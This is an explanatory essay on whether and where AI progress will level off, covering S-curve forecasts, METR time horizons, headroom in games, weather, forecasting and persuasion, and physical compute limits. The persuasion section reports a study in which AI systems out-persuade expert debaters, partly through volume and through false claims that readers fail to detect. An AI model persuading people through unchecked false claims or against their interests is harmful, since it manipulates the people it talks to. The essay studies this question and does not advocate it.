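Progress can continue after one technology levels off if another succeeds it. Ge and colleagues built this idea into a second model, which multiplies two components of AI ability, the base language model and reasoning. Developers add reasoning by training the base model to work through problems step by step, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve. On the fitted curves, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

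The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. METR's last logged update came before then, so its tracker can't yet show which curve fits the second half of 2026. Both curves may already be too low, because a doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 gives about six and a half hours in February 2026, roughly half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

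Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a longer sequence. Suppose $n$ technologies multiply each other, and each reaches its inflection point a fixed interval $\alpha$ after the one before:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

Here $x$ is time and $\sigma$ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. At first all $n$ technologies grow exponentially, and because they multiply, their growth rates add up to $n$. When one of them levels off, it stops contributing and the total rate falls by about one. Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly

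$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(n - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

The growth rate of this expression is $n - x/\alpha$, which declines steadily to zero. After the last inflection point, $f$ stays between 1/4 and 1.

The theorem shows how a series of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, but it doesn't help find the height of the plateau. The product levels off near 1 only because each component has a ceiling of 1. If better base models could multiply ability by 1,000 and reasoning could multiply it by 100, the ceiling would be 100,000 times the starting level. A third technology that multiplied ability by another 100 would raise the ceiling to ten million times the starting level. Ge and colleagues say that judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field.

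The theorem also fits poorly with the recent shortening of METR's doubling times, because it assumes that all technologies are already growing at the start, so growth can only slow down. The arrival of a new technology would explain the shorter doubling times better than the gradual exhaustion of old ones. The two-component model allows for such an arrival, because reasoning joins the base model partway through.

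Kurzweil's succession of computing methods has the same structure, and so does the airspeed record, which Astral Codex Ten uses as an example. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft might have predicted their top speed correctly but badly underestimated the speed of later aircraft. The succession stopped with ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The record still stands because the economic and regulatory will to develop anything better was lacking. The height of the plateau therefore depended on demand as well as engineering, and a forecaster could not have predicted either from a graph of early speeds.

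Modis points out that a large S-curve can consist of a cascade of smaller ones. Progress may slow because one technology is nearing its limit or because the whole sequence is, and the two cases can look alike until a successor technology appears.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied stacked S-curves to the history of AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

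| Wave | Fastest growth | Systems the wave adds in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

On this fit, the third wave fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and by 2040 the total number of systems is only about double the 2023 figure. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They got similar dates from the number of AI papers posted to a preprint server.

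The fit accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the data, compared with 94.5% for an exponential, but its ten adjustable numbers also make the data far easier to match. The data end in 2023, shortly before the fitted midpoint of the third wave, so they cover less than half of the curve whose ceiling matters most. The rule of thumb from Debecker and Modis doesn't extend to data that end before the midpoint.

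A bigger weakness is that the number of AI systems doesn't measure what they can do. GPT-2 counts as one system, as would a superintelligence. If training became so expensive that companies built fewer but better models, the count would flatten while ability rose. In the fit for systems built by industry alone, growth in the count peaks in late 2022, yet METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before.

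The table also gives little reason to think that past waves can predict the height of the next. The second was about four times as large as the first, and the third was 26 times as large as the second. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the present wave runs out, as happened with the previous two, and their equation does not limit the size of a fourth wave.

### How long trends last

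In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander focuses more on the timing of plateaus. His list of mistimed forecasts includes repeated United Nations projections that declines in countries' birth rates would level off, and yearly forecasts that growth in solar installations was about to slow. He ranks the fit by Ge and colleagues first because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

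These examples show that experts can announce a plateau too early, and more than once. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. For example, someone who predicted that the airspeed record would stall at the limit of ramjets would have been right.

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For people who treat AI as a black box, he recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%. The sum is

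$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} = 1 - \frac{7}{9} \approx 22\%$$

A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if more than seven-ninths of its life is already over. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life, the chance of that is two-ninths. The same reasoning gives even odds that the trend lasts at least seven more years.

The chance that the trend ends within two more years depends on when it started. Alexander says AI has been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. Counting from then makes the trend nine years old and lowers the chance to 18%. He also says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed. METR's time horizons began to grow faster in about 2024, which makes the trend only two years old and the chance 50%.

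The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. It comes from a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very persistent trends, in which the *median* remaining life is seven years. That tail makes the *mean* remaining life infinite. If the mean is seven years instead, the tail is thinner and the figure rises to $1 - (7/9)^2$, or about 40%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The 22% is best read as a reply to people who are sure that the trend is about to end, since even total ignorance wouldn't justify their confidence.

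None of these percentages refers to a height. To turn a date into a height, a forecaster also needs the growth rate. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months for two more years, it would rise about elevenfold, from 12 hours to about three weeks of full-time work. If it doubled every 89 days, it would rise about 300-fold, to nearly two years of full-time work. Over seven years, it would rise by a factor of about 4,000 at the slower rate and more than 400 million at the faster one. On a logistic curve, ability would double again after the inflection point.

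Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either describe the dynamics of AI progress or accept Lindy's Law as the default. But Lindy's Law doesn't favour any particular level, so anyone who claims that AI *will* reach one also has to describe those dynamics.

### What the graph measures

Some plateaus come from the way progress is measured. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. The table shows how often it would succeed at one-hour tasks as its time horizon grows.

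| 50% time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.93% |

Someone who tested only one-hour tasks would see rapid progress and then a plateau, even though the time horizon grew tenfold from each row to the next. The effect extends beyond toy examples, although real models don't fail at a constant rate. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues showing that ever-smaller gains in per-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

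The date of a bend can also depend on the scale. The logarithm of a logistic curve grows fastest at the beginning and slows down after that, so it has no inflection point. Ord argues that, as with chess ratings, the same AI progress could show increasing returns on one fairly natural scale and diminishing returns on another. Researchers have no agreed way to choose between such scales. A ceiling is still there after taking logarithms, since if $A$ cannot exceed $K$, then $\log A$ cannot exceed $\log K$. But a ceiling a million times human level looks much closer on a logarithmic axis.

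Combining many tests into one long scale can avoid the cap on a single test, because the harder tests still measure progress after models reach the top of the easier ones. Ge and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Ho and colleagues. It underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The units of such an index are a convention, like those of chess ratings, so a straight line on it could be an exponential on another scale. Steady gains in points would not show how far the ceiling is from human ability.

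A forecaster who compares only two models could report either rapid growth or near-stagnation from the same test results, depending on the success rate used. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon in Metavert's table roughly doubled, from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% time horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The confidence intervals are wide, though, and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over longer periods.

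An unbounded measure carries the opposite risk, because people can mistake a high reading for general intelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of a machine's reliability. As the machine's success rate approaches 100%, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, although nothing about the machine has become infinite. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they were.

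METR's tasks are mostly well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. METR reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Ord writes that a system with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning or to learn from a few examples. He adds that other systems could be much more capable than this one at the skills METR tests, by solving harder problems with far less computing power.

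## How much room is there above human performance?

Past progress doesn't show where AI will level off, but some tasks limit how well anyone or anything can do them. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Other tasks leave a lot of room to outperform the best people.

### Checkers, chess and Go

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, and their computers had worked on the proof, on and off, since 1989. The best human player was already close to perfect play. In 1992, the champion Marion Tinsley played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33.

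Chess leaves much more room. The Elo system predicts a player's share of the points, $E$, from the player's rating lead, $d$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In 2014, Magnus Carlsen reached a chess rating of 2,882, the highest of any person. The strongest chess programs, such as Stockfish, are rated roughly 3,600 on lists compiled from games between programs. With a 700-point lead, a program would score 98% of the possible points in games against Carlsen.

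That percentage isn't reliable, because Elo only measures differences between players who compete with each other or share opponents. People and programs now rarely play serious games against each other, so each group's ratings come from games within the group. Adding 500 points to every program's rating wouldn't change the predictions for games between programs. The programs are certainly stronger, though. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and ten years later a program could beat a grandmaster after starting a pawn down.

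Nobody knows how far chess programs are from perfect play. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who rates players by the quality of their moves, has estimated perfect play at roughly 3,600 on the human rating scale. But he relies on chess programs to judge the moves, so his method can't detect mistakes that the programs miss.

Draws also limit how far ahead a perfect player could get. From the normal starting position, the strongest programs draw nearly every game against each other, so tournament organisers make them start from lopsided openings. If a perfect player won two games in a hundred against such a program and drew the rest, it would score 51%, a lead of only seven Elo points. Its moves might still be far beyond anyone's understanding. Researchers have computed perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves.

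Go probably leaves more room still. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. On DeepMind's own scale, that version had a rating of 3,739, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 in 2017 and beat it by 100 games to none. Those ratings come mostly from games between related programs, so they are a poor measure of the distance to human players. Even the best programs are some way from perfect play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of the games with a strategy that a strong amateur could learn.

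### Chaos and the weather

Outside games, planning usually requires prediction, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error $e_0$ that doubles every $T$ days, the error after $t$ days is

$$e(t) = e_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level $E$, which happens after

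$$t^* = T \log_2 (E/e_0)$$

If the error in a forecast doubles every $T$ days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the forecast's useful life by $T \log_2 10$, or about $3.3\,T$, days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only the same amount. If the error doubles every five days, a tenfold improvement adds about 17 days and a millionfold improvement adds about 100.

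The traditional limit for weather forecasts is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. By the formula above, a forecast lasts two weeks if its starting error is about a seventh of the level that makes it useless. Better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely.

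The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 for a stricter limit. Errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in the detail of measurements extends forecasts by less than the last. If one tenfold improvement added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, halving each time, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Lorenz later accepted that his model left out processes that affect the actual limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

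Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran forecasts from the best available record of the atmosphere at 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They then compared each forecast with the weather that followed, traced the errors back through the model and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce them. After many rounds, the error at ten days was 86% lower on average, and the worst case improved by 77%.

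Forecasts from 61 of the starting times used more precise arithmetic and starting conditions fitted to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, they were useful for 27.5 days, and they still had some detectable skill at 33 days. The errors doubled about every 5.8 days over most of the first two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not ordinary forecasts. They present the result as proof that such conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast. When they put the same conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

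Researchers also dispute whether AI weather models reproduce the "butterfly effect", the rapid growth of tiny errors behind Lorenz's two-week limit, a question that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) addresses. If the models don't reproduce it, a search could find starting conditions that lead GraphCast to the recorded weather, even though disturbances too small for the model to represent helped to cause that weather. The limit is less certain than it was, but no machine has yet beaten it by this method in a real forecast.

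### Simulation and pattern recognition

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala asks how far and how easily AI could surpass human experts. He reviews research on expertise and concentrates on two abilities: recognising patterns, which lets experts see what kind of situation they face, and running mental simulations to work out what might happen next. He concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

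Simulation and pattern recognition have different ceilings. Chaos limits simulation because each tenfold gain in a model's accuracy extends a chaotic forecast by the same amount of time, so a thousandfold gain extends it by only three times that amount. Pattern recognition depends more on experience. A doctor sees a limited number of patients in a career, while a machine could learn from the records of millions, though it could learn only the patterns those records contain.

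Neither ceiling has to be close to human ability. But a review of human expertise can't show how much of the gap a machine would close on a particular task, and on some tasks the gap may already be small.

### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. In many others, they argue, chance causes most of the remaining error, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about another important task, persuading people to act against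 their own interests.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what such a limit would look like. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose an event's probability $p$ is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6. The expected score is 0.22, of which 0.21 is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor call this part "irreducible error". Knowing the probability perfectly would remove only the other 0.01, an improvement of less than 5%.

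But the size of that part depends on the information available. Suppose further research can divide these events into two groups, where two-thirds have a 90% chance of happening and one-third have a 30% chance. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the groups apart has an expected score of 0.13. A forecaster who can't would appear to be at the limit but would be far from it. AI might therefore do better by finding more information, even if it reasoned no better from the same facts.

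AI systems competing against people took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events over four months, including the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

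The result counts against the idea that skilled people are safe from AI competition in forecasting, but the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the Cup didn't test them as a team. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, has a separate contest that comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of ten leading bots. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The table adds the summer results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

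| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season. They did better as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four in summer. Many of the questions were about business or technology. In spring, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for asking who will win an election, and +3.47 on questions with numerical answers. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

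If people are close to the limit, the bots should catch up with them and then stop improving, but if people are far from it, the bots should overtake them and keep improving. Near-equality is consistent with both, and the change between spring and summer was too small to favour either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, calls the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for forecasting.

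Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in that test, whereas teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

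Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems just copy the prediction-market prices that ForecastBench gives them. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked the forecasters that had answered enough market questions and found that none clearly beat the prices, after allowing for the number tested. The prices might be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or the forecasters might rely on them too heavily.

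There is some evidence that forecasters can beat market prices. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. One race was still undecided, and 16 results from a single election are weak evidence because the same national swing affects many of them.

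Current AI forecasters also have faults that developers could fix. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that these systems can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. He concludes that they aren't close to their ceiling. AI may also have room to improve at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Experts whom Scott Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

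### Are people already near the limit in persuasion?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI persuaders moved it.

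| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies for debate, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI's.

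AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but it clearly matters in text-based persuasion. Still, the tie at equal length and speed is consistent with their broader view, since the AI systems' arguments weren't much more persuasive word for word.

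The number of factual claims, accurate or not, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A machine could therefore become more persuasive without knowing more about the subject.

None of these three experiments tested whether AI can get people to act against their own interests, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion. In the fourth, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

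Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence in their essay. Discussing an earlier test in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often donate willingly. A donation of a few pence shows even less about whether AI could talk someone into serious harm. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low. They also disabled copying and pasting, so they didn't test people with automated tools.

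Their results refute a broader claim that expert persuaders are already as persuasive as anything could be in a text conversation. The narrower prediction about self-interest remains untested. The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

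Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. Machines could never get ahead in that comparison, because a person could always pass on the machine's answer. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. The comparison is useful for judging how much power people might keep, but not how far performance on a task could exceed unaided human ability.

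### Limits on any reasoner

Some limits apply to all possible machines. Besides the physical limits on computing, Genewein and colleagues list logic, computational difficulty, incomplete information and the time it takes to act in the world.

**Logic** makes some problems impossible to solve in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. More intelligence can't remove this limit, although a machine can still settle many particular cases.

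Other problems take too long to solve. Suppose the best method for a problem with $n$ parts needs $2^n$ steps. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. The number of parts it can handle therefore grows only logarithmically with its speed, a limit similar to the one on chaotic forecasts.

These limits may be less restrictive in practice than they look. Genewein and colleagues note that many of them describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with much less computing power. Some of the limits also rest on unproved assumptions, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles grows exponentially in the worst case as the puzzles get larger. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations that AI models produced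 in 2026, though even a correct refutation would not make every hard problem easy.

**Incomplete information** limits even an ideal reasoner. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, shows why. It starts by considering every environment that a computer program could describe. If the shortest program for an environment is $\ell$ bits long, AIXI gives that environment an initial weight of about

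$$2^{-\ell}$$

AIXI gives an environment about a thousand times more starting weight than one whose description is ten bits longer. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward, averaged over all the environments that remain possible. It explores when the knowledge gained would increase that expected reward.

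No other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average across these environments than AIXI's, so AIXI sets a limit on how much any machine can learn from a given amount of data. It still makes mistakes, because it starts without the information to identify its environment. A more specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tasks.

No computer can run AIXI, so its score doesn't show how high a practical machine could get. For programs that approximate it by brute force, the computing power needed grows very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

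**The time physical processes take** also limits performance. A machine can replace an experiment with a simulation only if the simulation is accurate enough, and simulations of living organisms, economies and the weather often aren't. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, however good the design.

None of these limits depends on human ability, and Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement is possible. For example, nobody can yet deduce from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain.

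## How far away are the physical limits?

The limits on computing hardware are easier to quantify than the limits on what a reasoner could do with it. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates how far software and chip technology could still improve and how much the number of chips could grow. It gives these estimates in orders of magnitude of effective compute and sets aside regulation and other human constraints. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

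### Software

Forethought starts by assuming that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications) over a lifetime of learning. That is $10^{15}$ operations a second for about 30 years.

GPT-6 did not exist in March 2025, so Forethought had to guess how much computation its training would take. It assumed that the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave $10^{29}$ FLOP. If GPT-6 needed that much to learn roughly what a person learns with $10^{24}$ FLOP, it would be 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. In that case, better software could improve training efficiency by at least five orders of magnitude.

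Software could gain more if the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of the information they take in is poor. Forethought also considers the brain severely undertrained, with too little experience for its size. The brain evolved through blind search under biological constraints, and the large differences between people suggest that its design could be improved. Forethought uses an estimate from work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that all this adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total for software is therefore 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

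### Chips and Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Take a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1, and reset it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat $Q$ released at temperature $T$ raises their entropy by $Q/T$, which gives

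$$Q \geq kT \ln 2$$

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

One joule is therefore enough for about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Forethought converts this into arithmetic using an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. The operation loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought rounds to ten erasures per operation. The limit is then $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about $10^{13}$, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, rounded down to 6 in the totals. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could achieve only about two of these.

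The limit falls with temperature, but cooling a computer on Earth doesn't reduce total energy use, because even a perfect refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold computer saves.

Reversible computing could escape Landauer's limit, which applies only when a machine merges several possible states into one. A machine that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 can't recover the original numbers. If it keeps the 5 and the 2, it can work out the 3 and run the step backwards. No states have merged, so thermodynamics requires no minimum heat. The leftover numbers would eventually fill the memory, but the machine can copy out its answer and then run the computation in reverse, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes extra memory and steps, and the machine would also have to run slowly, because energy losses in real devices grow with speed.

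### Energy and the number of chips

Forethought uses energy to estimate how many chips the world could run. AI chips consume about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another nine.

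These figures describe what physics allows, and nobody plans to build anything on that scale. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times that would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| What improves | Orders of magnitude added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
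| Chip production, using all the Sun's output | 9 more | 32 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate a pace of about one order of magnitude a year from all sources together. At that pace, the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would last until around 2049.

### Checking the estimate

Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take about $10^{29}$ operations, which has turned out to be too high. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, but its hardware allows a rough estimate. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Nvidia's chief executive says the training used about 100,000 chips or more, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it was the company's first training run to use more than 100,000. Chips of this generation can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. If 100,000 of them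 ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about $10^{27}$ operations. That is a hundredth of Forethought's figure, and the same chips would need about 30 years to reach $10^{29}$.

OpenAI had stopped following the old trend before Astra. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Forethought's figure is closer to what chip factories might support for a training run in 2030, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates at $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

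With $10^{27}$ in place of $10^{29}$, the gap between GPT-6 and the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. The comparison also holds only if GPT-6 is about as capable as a person. If it is more capable, it got more out of its training and the gap is even smaller. The estimate of 4 to 10 further orders of magnitude beyond the brain doesn't depend on GPT-6.

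The figure for the brain is just as uncertain. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation for the Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The method based on modelling the brain's mechanisms gave between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second. Forethought's lifetime figure corresponds to the middle of that range, so it could be a hundred times too high or too low.

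It isn't clear what counts as an "operation" in a brain. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a debate over the brain's efficiency, points out that a computer's FLOP rate measures work anyone can check, because the machine takes in pairs of numbers and returns the results. By that test, a person who needs a couple of minutes to multiply two numbers performs less than 0.01 FLOP a second. The figure of $10^{15}$ instead describes the work a computer might have to do to imitate the signals between neurons. A better program might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations.

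The range of 4 to 10 has the weakest support. Davidson explains in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that he asked various people how learning could improve on the brain and to guess the size of the gains, then had others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider, with more probability on both small and enormous gains.

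Forethought then adds the orders of magnitude, which amounts to multiplying the gains. This is sound for chips and energy, because operations per joule times joules gives operations. Multiplying in the software gains is less safe. An algorithm that is a thousand times more efficient on today's chips may lose part of that advantage on a machine near Landauer's limit, which might have to work slowly or at low precision. Some of the software gains also depend on better training data, which more chips won't necessarily supply. Treating the gains as independent probably makes the totals too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

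### Why software must stop improving

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, argue that software on fixed hardware must eventually reach a limit. A computer with $n$ bits of memory can hold at most $2^n$ different programs. That number is finite, so on any given measure, one of the programs must be at least as good as all the others. Once the computer runs that program, changing the software can't improve its performance on that measure.

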